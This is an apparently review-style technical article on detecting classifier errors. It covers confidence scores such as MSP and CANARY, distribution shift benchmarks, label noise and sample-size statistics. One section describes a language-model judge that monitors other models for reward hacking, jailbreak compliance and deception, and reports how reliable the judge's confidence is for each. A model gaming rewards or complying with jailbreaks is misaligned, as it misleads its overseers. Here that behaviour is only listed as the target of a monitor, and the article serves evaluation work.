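Dividing every logit by the same temperature can change how MSP ranks inputs when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Rabanser and Papernot (2025), gives an example in which one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their MSPs are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks higher.

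Changing the temperature can reorder many pairs of inputs, because two inputs change places if their MSPs cross once between the old temperature and the new one. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are too rare to matter because two inputs have equal MSPs only at isolated temperatures, but the order can stay reversed beyond those temperatures. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuning the temperature cut the rescaled AURC by more than half.

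In their own experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling did leave the ranking nearly unchanged. They had trained those networks with the standard loss and fitted the temperature to make the probabilities accurate, so the networks may have resembled VGG16, where temperature scaling had nothing to correct. Whether temperature scaling helps therefore depends on how developers trained the network and what they tune the temperature for.

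### CANARY on five backbones

Detectors that use a network's features depend even more on the architecture. Shin and Kim tested CANARY, which combines MSP with a distance in feature space, on two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B) and three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4). They compared it with 19 other detectors, including MSP, on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet: 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each, the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, and the paintings, toys and other renditions of objects in ImageNet-R.

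The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 shifts for some of the detectors:

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| SIRC (Residual) | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| fDBD | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| RMDS | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Deep kNN | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

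SIRC adjusts a softmax score by how unusual the features are, and fDBD uses the features' distance from the boundaries between classes. RMDS fits normal distributions to the features, measures the distance to the nearest class, and corrects it for the distance to the training data as a whole. Deep kNN uses the distance to the nearest training examples of any class.

RMDS was close behind MSP on the two convolutional networks but no better than chance on ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-R, RMDS beat MSP when the classifier was Swin-B, with an AUROC of 0.831 against 0.820. With ViT-B/16, RMDS scored 0.404 against MSP's 0.827, so it usually ranked an error above a correct output.

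The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of everyday objects, RMDS scored 0.819 on the same ViT-B/16, almost level with MSP at 0.822. A good result for one combination of detector, network and data is weak evidence of how well a different combination will perform.

CANARY was much steadier. Across the 385 combinations of five backbones and 77 shifts, it matched or beat MSP in 382 by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC. At worst, its AUROC was 0.0002 below MSP's, while TrustScore fell as much as 0.133 below and RMDS as much as 0.438.

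Shin and Kim chose e-AURC to compare backbones with different accuracies, although e-AURC still depends on accuracy. That dependence doesn't affect the count of 382, because each cell compares two scores for the same classifier on the same images.

The count says nothing about the size of the gains, which were often tiny:

| Backbone | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP, ordinary images | CANARY's weight on MSP | Average AUROC gain on the shifts |
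|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.08 points |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.12 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.45 points |
| ViT-B/16, second version | 85.1% | 0.865 | 0.80 | 0.42 points |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.79 points |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.88 points |

The gains are in percentage points of AUROC, and the second ViT-B/16 isn't one of the five main backbones. On the first two networks, CANARY gives MSP 95% of the weight, so its ranking can't differ much from MSP's. This helps explain why the gains are small and there are no serious losses.

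The weaker MSP was on ordinary images, the more CANARY tended to add on shifted ones. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law. It would let developers estimate the benefit from ordinary validation data alone. Accuracy is a much poorer guide, since ResNet-50 was the least accurate of the six networks and had one of the smallest gains.

CANARY gained 0.08 points on the version of ViT-B/16 with the stronger MSP and 0.42 on the other. On ObjectNet, the gains were about zero and 1.04 points, respectively. Both versions have the same architecture, so it can't explain the difference. Shin and Kim attribute it to the quality of MSP, but fine-tuning also changes the features that CANARY measures, and one pair of networks isn't enough to separate the two causes.

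They acknowledge that they observed the law on nine ImageNet backbones but did not derive it mathematically, and that it may take a different form elsewhere.

CANARY wasn't the best detector on every network. On ResNet-50, it was practically tied with SIRC (Residual). On DINOv2, a backbone trained without labels, another version of SIRC averaged an AUROC of 0.855 against CANARY's 0.854, although that version trailed CANARY on all five main backbones. On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, fDBD beat CANARY by 0.5 and 1.1 points. On ViT-L/16, a larger relative of ViT-B/16, CANARY fell slightly below MSP in 11 of 77 cells.

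The 19 methods compared with CANARY included neither a tuned temperature nor MaxLogit-pNorm. CANARY helped most where MSP was weak, and Cattelan and Silva fixed weak MSP by tuning one number, without storing features. Some of CANARY's gain on EfficientNet-B4 or Swin-B might therefore come from the logits alone. Testing this would require running both methods on the same backbones and then combining them.

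### How far from perfect, and why?

To handle differences between networks, Rabanser and Papernot compare each one with a perfect detector, which accepts every correct output before any error. For a classifier with accuracy a, the perfect detector's accuracy on accepted outputs is 1 up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the best possible accuracy at 90% coverage is 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%. If the real system reaches 85%, the gap is 3.9 percentage points. The average gap over all levels of coverage is e-AURC.

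They list five sources of the gap:

1. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best classifier would sometimes be wrong about them.
2. The classifier is too simple to learn the best rule.
3. The confidence score ranks outputs in the wrong order.
4. The test set is finite, so the measured gap varies by chance.
5. Training stopped short of the best solution, or the data changed after training.

Their experiments varied some of these sources separately. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, a small convolutional network had the largest gap, while ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50 came closer to the perfect curve. The gap was also larger on images that human annotators disagreed about how to label. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than temperature scaling or a modified training procedure did.

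The five sources add up to an upper limit on the gap, but they overlap. If a classifier mislabels a clear image and the detector accepts the output, the mistake counts as both a weakness of the classifier and a ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources interact. A stronger backbone often improves both ranking and accuracy, so the analysis can't show how much of a gain comes from the detector.

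They also describe a way to check whether a network's features contain unused information about its errors. They trained a small network on the features of a ResNet-18 to predict which outputs were wrong, and compared its predictions with the classifier's confidence (MSP). The small network added almost nothing on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and the car dataset it predicted errors considerably better than MSP, with or without temperature scaling. The comparison used squared error, which rewards accurate probabilities as well as good ranking, so it may overstate how much a detector could improve the ranking. The check could still save developers from building a feature-based detector for a network where MSP already captures nearly all the available information about errors.

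### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison of detectors tests them all on the same trained weights, predicted labels and test images. Using the same architecture isn't enough, as the two versions of ViT-B/16 show. Every detector, including MSP, should also get the same labelled data for tuning, because an untuned MSP can make a complicated detector look better than it is. Evaluators can then repeat the comparison on other networks and report each detector's difference from MSP on each network, since an average alone would hide a sharp drop in performance like that of RMDS on ViT-B/16.

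Comparing across architectures is legitimate when the goal is to choose a complete system to deploy. Accuracy is then part of the result, and suitable measures are AUGRC, the expected cost, or the coverage available at a required accuracy. Each classifier should use its best available confidence score. Otherwise, the comparison may repeat the mistake of rejecting EfficientNet-V2-XL for a fault that is easy to fix. It is also reasonable to compare networks that differ in one training choice, as long as the conclusion is about that choice and not about detectors in general.

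If only results from different classifiers are available, evaluators can't compare the AUROC figures directly, but they can limit the comparison to images that both classifiers labeled the same way, so that both detectors are tested on the same errors. However, this excludes every image that only one classifier got wrong, and those images may matter most when choosing between the two systems.

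## Does the best detector stay best on other data?

The ranking of detectors can also change when the architecture stays the same and only the data change. On slides of lymph-node tissue, Jaeger and colleagues found that averaging a vision transformer's probabilities over 50 dropout passes gave a slightly better (lower) AURC than plain MSP. On slides from a new hospital, averaging did much worse, with an AURC of 0.304 against 0.063 for plain MSP.

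### Altered images, new subgroups and new classes

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of change with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. A camera fault may blur a photograph of an ape, or the ape may belong to a breed missing from the training data. In both cases "ape" is still the correct label, and the classifier may well output it. But if the input is a meerkat or a house number, both possible outputs, "ape" and "bear", are wrong, so a good detector should always raise an alarm.

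Earlier research mostly tested these cases separately. Papers on misclassification detection used ordinary test images, while papers on out-of-distribution detection used only new classes. Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for a better benchmark:

1. A single score should apply to every type of detector and include any effect the detector has on the classifier's accuracy.
2. The tests should cover many realistic causes of error, including blurred images and new subgroups.
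3. If there is a classifier, the benchmark should test whether detectors find its errors, not whether they find unusual inputs.

The FD-Shifts benchmark uses six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), everyday objects and animals (BREEDS), wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam) and tissue slides (CAMELYON). It includes tests with CIFAR images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths, new subgroups on four datasets, and new classes mixed in on four. The detectors include MSP, entropy, the largest logit, dropout versions of these scores, ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class.

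The table gives the AURC of five detectors on small convolutional networks. The last column gives results on a mix of CIFAR-100 images and images of classes the network never learned.

| Detector | Wildlife | Wildlife, new cameras | Tissue | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 with new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.0101 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.321 |
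| MSP with dropout | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.0069 | 0.151 | 0.081 | 0.318 |
| Largest logit | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.0101 | 0.143 | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| ConfidNet | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.0050 | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| DeepGamblers | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.0041 | 0.218 | 0.089 | 0.291 |

Four detectors are best in at least one column. DeepGamblers is best on ordinary tissue slides but the worst of the five on slides from a new hospital. ConfidNet beats MSP on both sets of tissue slides, but its AURC on the wildlife photographs is more than twice MSP's.

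Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. MSP, with or without dropout, was the best or close to the best on everything except new classes. The tissue results fit this conclusion least well, but they also varied so much between training runs that the researchers averaged ten runs instead of the usual five. Plain MSP doesn't lead in any column of the table, but where it trails on familiar classes, the gap is small. Its AURC is 0.006 worse than that of DeepGamblers on ordinary tissue slides and 0.075 better at the new hospital.

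The dropout version needs far more computation, and some of its lead comes from a more accurate classifier. On ordinary CIFAR images, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the lower AURC (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100).

### How rounding can handicap MSP

MSP can also score worse than other detectors because of rounding. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't represent any value between about 0.99999994 and 1. If a classifier is extremely confident, many of its top probabilities round to exactly 1, and MSP can no longer rank those outputs against each other.

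Jaeger and colleagues found that this loss of numerical precision affected even the default settings. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP had an AUROC of 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. For the convolutional network, which was less confident, the AUROC was 0.937 with both. Low precision can therefore make MSP look much worse than it is on an easy dataset, even though the classifier and its errors are the same. Storing the logits and computing the softmax in 64 bits avoids the problem, as does dividing the logits by a suitable temperature before computing the softmax.

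### What later work has changed

MSP is still the usual baseline. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites 2023 work to support the view that MSP remains the best confidence score across many datasets and architectures. But tuned formulas for the logits have corrected its poor performance on many ImageNet networks, and CANARY matched or slightly outperformed MSP in nearly every test on shifted images.

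Kalita and Singh (October 2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested an alternative to MSP. They altered each image slightly in six ways: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered images that keep the original label, and 1 minus the average change in the top probability. If five of the six altered images keep the label and the top probability changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.89.

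On unaltered test images, consistency detected errors less well than MSP in every family of networks. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP. It also took 8 to 15 times as long, because it needs seven passes through the network and, presumably, because altering the images takes time.

Kalita and Singh's explanation starts from the gap between the two largest logits, which is 1 if the logits are 3, 2 and 0. An alteration can then make the second class win only if the fall in the first logit and the rise in the second add up to at least 1. A small gap makes the label easy to flip and also makes MSP low, so both scores mostly flag the same images. Consistency can add information beyond MSP only if alterations move the logits of wrong outputs more than those of right outputs with the same gap. Kalita and Singh tested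 this directly and found an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

Consistency was more useful when the network's confidence was distorted. It beat the logit gap on images with added noise, but not on kinds of change missing from its training. It also separated deliberately manipulated images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. The attack had made the network more confident in its wrong answers, so MSP was higher for manipulated images than for clean ones more often than not.

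### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Detecting manipulated images is a different task from detecting errors, and so is detecting unusual images in general. Suppose a classifier that tells cats from dogs receives these 100 photographs:

| Photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cats and dogs | 74 | 6 |
| Cats and dogs in dim light | 8 | 2 |
| Frogs | 0 | 10 |

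A perfect out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm on all 20 dim photographs and frogs and on nothing else. As an error detector, it catches 12 of 18 errors, a recall of 67%, and 8 of its 20 alarms are false. It misses the six errors on ordinary photographs because those inputs are not out of distribution.

Classifiers often make errors on ordinary inputs. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 test, the classifier made 708 errors, and in 133 of them it mislabeled a cat as a dog or a dog as a cat, although it had learned both classes.

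*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) includes the opposite case, an unusual input with a correct output. The detector relates an image's features to concepts such as "wheels" and "ears" and compares the pattern with those of clean and manipulated images. One attack fooled the classifier on every image, and the detector caught 68% of the manipulated images. The detector caught only 10% of the images from a weaker attack, but the classifier still labeled 96% of all images from that attack correctly, so there were few errors to find. The results for ordinary errors are unusable because they contradict each other, with the detector reported to catch at least half of the errors in every class but only 16% overall.

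Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the mismatch on a larger scale in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They combined each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with nine sets of unusual images: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with attacks. Using two network designs gave 54 tests. They first simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known source of each image.

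In the 18 tests with new classes, the detector's median recall for errors was below 93%. All its alarms were correct, because any prediction the classifier makes on a class it wasn't trained on is wrong. On altered and attacked images, the detector's recall was even lower and many of its alarms were false. For example, at one level of brightness, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 13 percentage points but stayed above 80%. If the detector flags all those images as unusual, more than four in five of the alarms are false.

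The recall figure also depends on how many new-class images the evaluators add. Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong, and the evaluators add 1,000 new-class images. A perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. With 10 new-class images, it catches 10 of 60, or 17%. If a deployed classifier rarely receives new-class images, the detector would therefore miss far more than 7% of its errors.

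Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that the results depended on whether the target was errors or unusual inputs. Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for unusual inputs. Building it only from training images that the classifier got right raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Its average precision stayed at 0.68, although tests found a slight but statistically significant drop. The change adds no runtime overhead, and it helps because even a few misclassified training images can greatly widen the accepted range. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images.

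A detector still needs to handle new classes, because improving the classifier's accuracy on known classes can't prevent errors on new ones. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unusual inputs in tests of error detection and scoring them by whether the classifier's output is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues report results for new classes separately, leaving out ordinary images that the classifier got wrong so that these don't obscure how well a detector handles new classes.

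Out-of-distribution methods do have an advantage when the data include new classes. For a vision transformer trained on house numbers and tested with CIFAR-10 images mixed in, AURC was 0.049 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.053 for MSP. If the researchers used the full standard test sets, about 28% of the images belonged to new classes and even a perfect ordering would have an AURC of about 0.044, so the Mahalanobis distance removed nearly half of MSP's avoidable AURC. But on house numbers alone, its AURC was 30% higher than MSP's (0.0052 against 0.0040), so the better choice depends on how often new classes appear.

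### Medical images

Medical images have their own benchmarks, including one that Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker published in 2022. Jaeger and colleagues list it among the studies that measure only how well scores rank errors. According to Kalita and Singh, no score was best in every setting in a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift.

Their own experiments allow a direct comparison between medical and other images, because they used the same four convolutional designs and the same training recipe on each dataset. The networks had learned their features from ImageNet, and only the final layer was new. The medical dataset, OCTMNIST, contains retinal scans in four classes: three eye conditions and normal. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors:

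| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (objects and animals) | Landscapes and buildings | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 |
| Entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 |
| Largest logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 |
| Consistency | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 |

All four scores performed worst, or nearly so, on the retinal scans. MSP and entropy performed similarly on every dataset, but consistency did far better than the largest logit on landscapes and buildings and much worse on the retinal scans. A developer who chose a backup score using one type of image could easily pick the wrong one for another.

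The effect of each alteration also depends on the dataset. JPEG compression changed the label on 21.7% of CIFAR-10 images but only 2.3% of retinal scans, while slight noise changed the label on 6.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 21.9% of retinal scans. Rotating by 2°, one of the six checks, had no effect on the retinal scans. They are only 28 pixels wide, so the rotation moves even the corner pixels less than half a pixel horizontally or vertically, and rounding to the nearest pixel restores the original image. In the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, the corners move just over half a pixel, which is enough to change the image.

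Many wrong answers on the retinal scans were also stable, and stability is weak evidence of correctness when a network is consistently wrong. ResNet-18 was right 62.9% of the time, yet its label stayed the same under 91.3% of all alterations, or 89.6% without the rotation. Even if no correct label changed under the remaining alterations, the wrong labels must have stayed the same under at least 72% of them on average.

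Part of the problem was that the mix of conditions differed between the training and test images. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of training images but 25% of test images, while normal scans fell from 47% to 25%. A network trained on few cases of drusen will tend to label doubtful ones as normal.

A developer who knows the new class proportions can correct the probabilities by multiplying each one by its class's new share, dividing by the old share, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a network gives a scan probabilities of 0.60 for normal, 0.30 for drusen and 0.05 for each of the other two conditions. After the correction, drusen has a probability of 0.66 and normal has 0.23, so the label changes to drusen. Kalita and Singh closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy by correcting the proportions. The same problem could arise when a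 hospital uses a classifier on patients who are sicker than those in the training data.

### Tabular data

There is much less evidence on tabular data. The rerun by Pinconschi and colleagues produced no usable tabular result for SelfChecker, the clear winner on CIFAR-10, so it can't show whether the best detector for images is also best for tables. But there are several reasons to expect differences.

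Many tabular tasks have only two classes, and MSP, entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities then rank outputs identically. Choosing among them therefore makes no difference for a yes-or-no loan decision, though it can matter a great deal on ImageNet. On the tissue slides in FD-Shifts, which are either tumor or normal, MSP and entropy did have the same AURC with the convolutional network: 0.0101 on ordinary slides and 0.143 on slides from the new hospital.

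Distances raise a different problem because the columns of a table have different units. Suppose a detector compares a 30-year-old loan applicant who earns $40,000 with two earlier applicants, a 70-year-old who earned $40,500 and a 31-year-old who earned $42,000. With unscaled numbers, the 70-year-old is about four times closer, since a difference of one dollar counts as much as a difference of one year. If the developer divides ages by 20 and incomes by 20,000, the 31-year-old is about 18 times closer. If a nearest-neighbor detector such as TrustScore computes distances directly from the input columns, its results can therefore depend on how developers scale them.

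Consistency checks are also harder to design for tabular data. Slightly brightening a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but no change to a row of financial data is equally safe. A small change in income could move an applicant across a real lending limit, and then the label should change. On the other hand, a table's columns have fixed meanings, so limits on individual features are easier to define than limits on pixels. DeepInfer is based on such limits, and its results show that easily defined limits don't guarantee useful alarms.

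### Language models as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier by answering a fixed question about a text. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Jev judged whether another language model had misbehaved, for example by complying with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around safety training. The benchmark covers ten kinds of misbehavior, with outputs from five small open models.

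The study involves two separate detection tasks. Jev detects misbehavior, with a median AUROC of 0.886 across 31 benchmarks for a simple yes-or-no question. Jev also makes mistakes, and its confidence can help to identify them. If p is the probability of "yes", its confidence is the distance between p and 0.5, which ranks answers exactly as MSP does. Over about 10,000 answers, Jev was right 80.6% of the time, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.780. The result depended heavily on the subject:

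| Misbehavior that Jev was judging | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting the grading instead of doing the task) | 0.878 |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

On social bias, Jev's confidence was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the tenth of answers with the highest confidence were all wrong. This seems to be because the question didn't match the label, which depended on whether two texts, written for people of different genders or races, differed in a stereotyped way. About 90% of pairs had the label "yes", but Jev's average probability of "yes" was only 35%. For example, if two pairs are both labeled "yes" and Jev gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.55, it is wrong about the first with a confidence of 0.40 and right about the second with a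 confidence of 0.05, so the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

This is weak evidence about social bias itself. The main benchmarks contain only 199 items on it, and the labels came from another language model whose judgments nobody had checked against people's. But the result does show that evaluators can't tell from confidence scores when a classifier is doing a different task from the one they intended.

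Confidence was still useful on the whole. When Guo and colleagues kept only the more confident half of Jev's answers, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 93.1%. Flagging the less confident half would catch about 82% of errors, but would also flag about 42% of correct answers.

Calculating the confidence adds almost no cost once Jev has run, but responding to the alarms can be expensive. Running Jev once over 19 of the benchmarks cost $0.30, compared with $18.96 for the language models that normally score them. Sending the half of the items with the lowest confidence to those models would raise the total to about $9.80, if every item cost the same to judge, and reduce the saving from a factor of 63 to about 2. Sending only the least confident tenth would cost about $2.20 in total but catch fewer errors.

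Text data poses a further difficulty because its labels often come from another language model. Guo and colleagues compared Jev and the usual scoring model with ratings from five people on 1,360 responses to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 116 responses, and Jev matched the human ratings on 57 of those. A benchmark that treated the scoring model's labels as the truth would count those 57 correct answers as errors and penalize a detector for accepting them.

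## How much do many models and datasets prove, and how should they be combined?

Recall depends only on the inputs the classifier got wrong, and a good classifier gets few wrong. A test set with thousands of images can therefore contain little evidence about recall, and running more networks on the same images adds less evidence than the same number of independent results would.

### How many errors does a test need?

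Each German Credit network in DeepInfer's original evaluation made 2 errors on 200 inputs, so a detector's measured recall on each network can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a detector catches both errors, its measured recall is 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true recall extends down to 16%.

With more errors, the usual approximation for the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

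where r is recall and n is the number of errors. ConvNet, the most accurate network that Xiao and colleagues tested, made 64 errors on the 10,000 MNIST images. For a recall of 0.6, the margin is 12 percentage points either way. SelfChecker caught 40 of these errors, while Dissector and ConfidNet each caught 39, so its lead was one image.

The false alarm rate is much more certain than recall because it comes from the 9,936 images the model classified correctly. SelfChecker's rate of 0.23% has a margin of about 0.1 percentage points. AUROC, like recall, is less certain because it depends on the small number of errors. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.90 measured on 64 errors has a margin of about 0.05 either way.

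Solving the formula for n gives the number of errors needed for a margin d:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

The table shows what this means for a recall of 0.6:

| Margin | Errors needed | Labelled inputs at 95% accuracy | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 92 | 1,800 | 9,200 | 92,000 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 7,400 | 37,000 | 369,000 |
| ±2 points | 2,305 | 46,000 | 230,000 | 2.3 million |

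The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If a car's camera misreads the same sign in 30 consecutive frames, those 30 errors carry little more information than one.

### Finding errors without labeling everything

Evaluators can label fewer images by looking for errors where they are most common, but this biases their estimate of recall unless they correct for it. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 of 100,000 unlabelled images wrong. The detector catches 90% of the 800 errors among the 10,000 images with the lowest MSP, but only 10% of the 200 errors among the other 90,000 images. Its true recall is (720 + 20) / 1,000, or 74%.

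The team labels 5,000 images from each group and finds about 400 low-confidence errors and 11 high-confidence ones. A plain count gives a recall of about 88%, which is too high because the sample contains too many of the easy errors. To correct this, the team divides each count by the chance that an image was selected. That chance was one in two for low-confidence images and one in 18 for high-confidence images, so each low-confidence error counts as 2 and each high-confidence error as 18. The weighted totals are about 800 and 200 errors, and the corrected recall is about 74%.

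This sample contains four times as many errors as a random 10,000 images would, but the margin is about 8 points with either method. Most of the uncertainty comes from the high-confidence errors, because the team has only 11 of them, each with a weight of 18. Labeling about 2,400 low-confidence and 7,600 high-confidence images would reduce the margin to about 7 points. For estimating recall, it is therefore better to label mostly high-confidence images.

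*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the sampling as labels come in. It predicts which groups of records contribute most to the remaining uncertainty, samples those groups more often, and corrects for this with the same kind of weights. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as every unchecked record has some chance of selection, and the interval stays valid whenever the auditor stops. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method typically took 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same guarantee. The paper also extends the method to recall and F1. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) presents five sampling techniques for the related problem of estimating a network's accuracy without bias while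 exposing as many of its errors as possible.

Comparing two detectors can require far fewer labels than measuring either one, because the difference between them depends only on outputs where one raises an alarm and the other doesn't. Suppose two detectors each raise 2,000 alarms on 100,000 outputs, and 1,500 of those alarms are on the same outputs. They disagree on 1,000 outputs, and labeling those shows exactly how many more errors one detector catches and how many more false alarms it raises. It doesn't reveal either detector's recall, because nobody has counted the errors that both missed.

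### When the label is wrong and the classifier is right

Test labels contain mistakes too. If an image of a 4 has the label "9" and the classifier answers "4", the benchmark counts the correct output as an error. If a detector then rightly accepts that output, the benchmark counts it as a missed error.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten common datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each flagged label (or each one in a random sample, for the two largest datasets). The true rates could be higher because nobody reviewed the labels the program didn't flag.

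Later audits of ImageNet found more mistakes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its 50,000 validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images showed objects from several classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared these new labels with an earlier relabelling and found error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings disagreed about whether the original label was right for 14% of images, so even the corrected labels are somewhat uncertain.

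The next table sets these rates beside the error rates of some classifiers:

| Test set | Wrong labels | Classifier error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | 0.64% (ConvNet) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% to 0.8% | 0.8% (best in Guo's tests) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 30% (ResNet-20) |
| ImageNet | 6% to 16% | 24% (ResNet-50) |

As classifiers improve, they make fewer real errors, but most label mistakes remain. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 93% accuracy, Guo found that 5% to 6.5% of the counted errors were on wrongly labelled images. The best classifier made about as many errors as there were wrong labels, so if it failed on about half of the wrongly labelled images, as was typical, nearly half of its counted errors would come from bad labels. On ImageNet, the share of counted errors that came from wrong labels rose from 18% for AlexNet (2012) to 42% for the most accurate classifier. Of the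 images that all 66 main classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label.

Wrong labels alone can make a detector look worse on a better classifier, because they account for a larger share of its counted errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of real errors and flags 5% of correct outputs, whether or not their labels are right. If 18% of the counted errors are actually correct outputs with wrong labels, its measured recall is 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 67%. If 42% are, it is 49%. The actual drop might be smaller, since many wrongly labelled images are cluttered or ambiguous, and the detector would flag them more often than other correct outputs.

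Wrong labels also affect small test sets. On MNIST, reviewers agreed on a class different from the label for 10 images. If ConvNet predicted the reviewers' class for all 10, only 54 of its 64 recorded errors were real, and between 30 and 40 of SelfChecker's 40 correct alarms flagged real errors. SelfChecker's recall would then be between 56% and 74%, before allowing for sampling error.

Wrong labels can also be concentrated in a few classes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, puts the rate of erroneous labels at 10.5% overall but 31% for letters, mostly because letters are hard to tell from memos. A detector's recall for letters on that benchmark would therefore mean very little.

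When errors are few, people can recheck the label of every one. A classifier with 99% accuracy, for example, makes about 100 errors on 10,000 images. The people rechecking should not know which errors the detector flagged. If they rechecked only the missed errors, they could remove misses from the count but not detected errors, so recall could only go up. They should also recheck a random sample of the outputs counted as correct, because a classifier can make the same mistake as the label.

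AI models can't yet replace people at finding wrong labels. Guo counted a label as wrong when both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected it. This rule found 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet images chosen because classifiers fail on them, and 47% on random ImageNet images. On a sample from ImageNet-A, it found only one of the 14 or so wrong labels that a human annotator had identified.

### Too few errors to learn from

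Some detectors, including Prophecy, are also harder to train when errors are scarce. If only 1% of the training outputs are wrong, a decision tree that always answers "correct" is 99% accurate, so learning rules for errors can raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

When Pinconschi and colleagues retrained Prophecy for CIFAR-10 on balanced data, its published MCC rose from 0.06 to 0.50 (0.20 to 0.47 with the swapped columns corrected). The corrected counts show where the gain came from:

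| Training data | Errors caught, of 1,955 | False alarms, of 8,045 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 186 | 91 |
| Balanced | 1,423 | 1,511 |

The balanced version raised more than ten times as many alarms, which is an improvement if a missed error is more than about 1.15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the two are equally harmful, the balanced version is worse than the original and slightly worse than having no detector. Balancing trains the trees on data where errors are as common as correct outputs, so developers should reset the alarm threshold using data with the real error rate.

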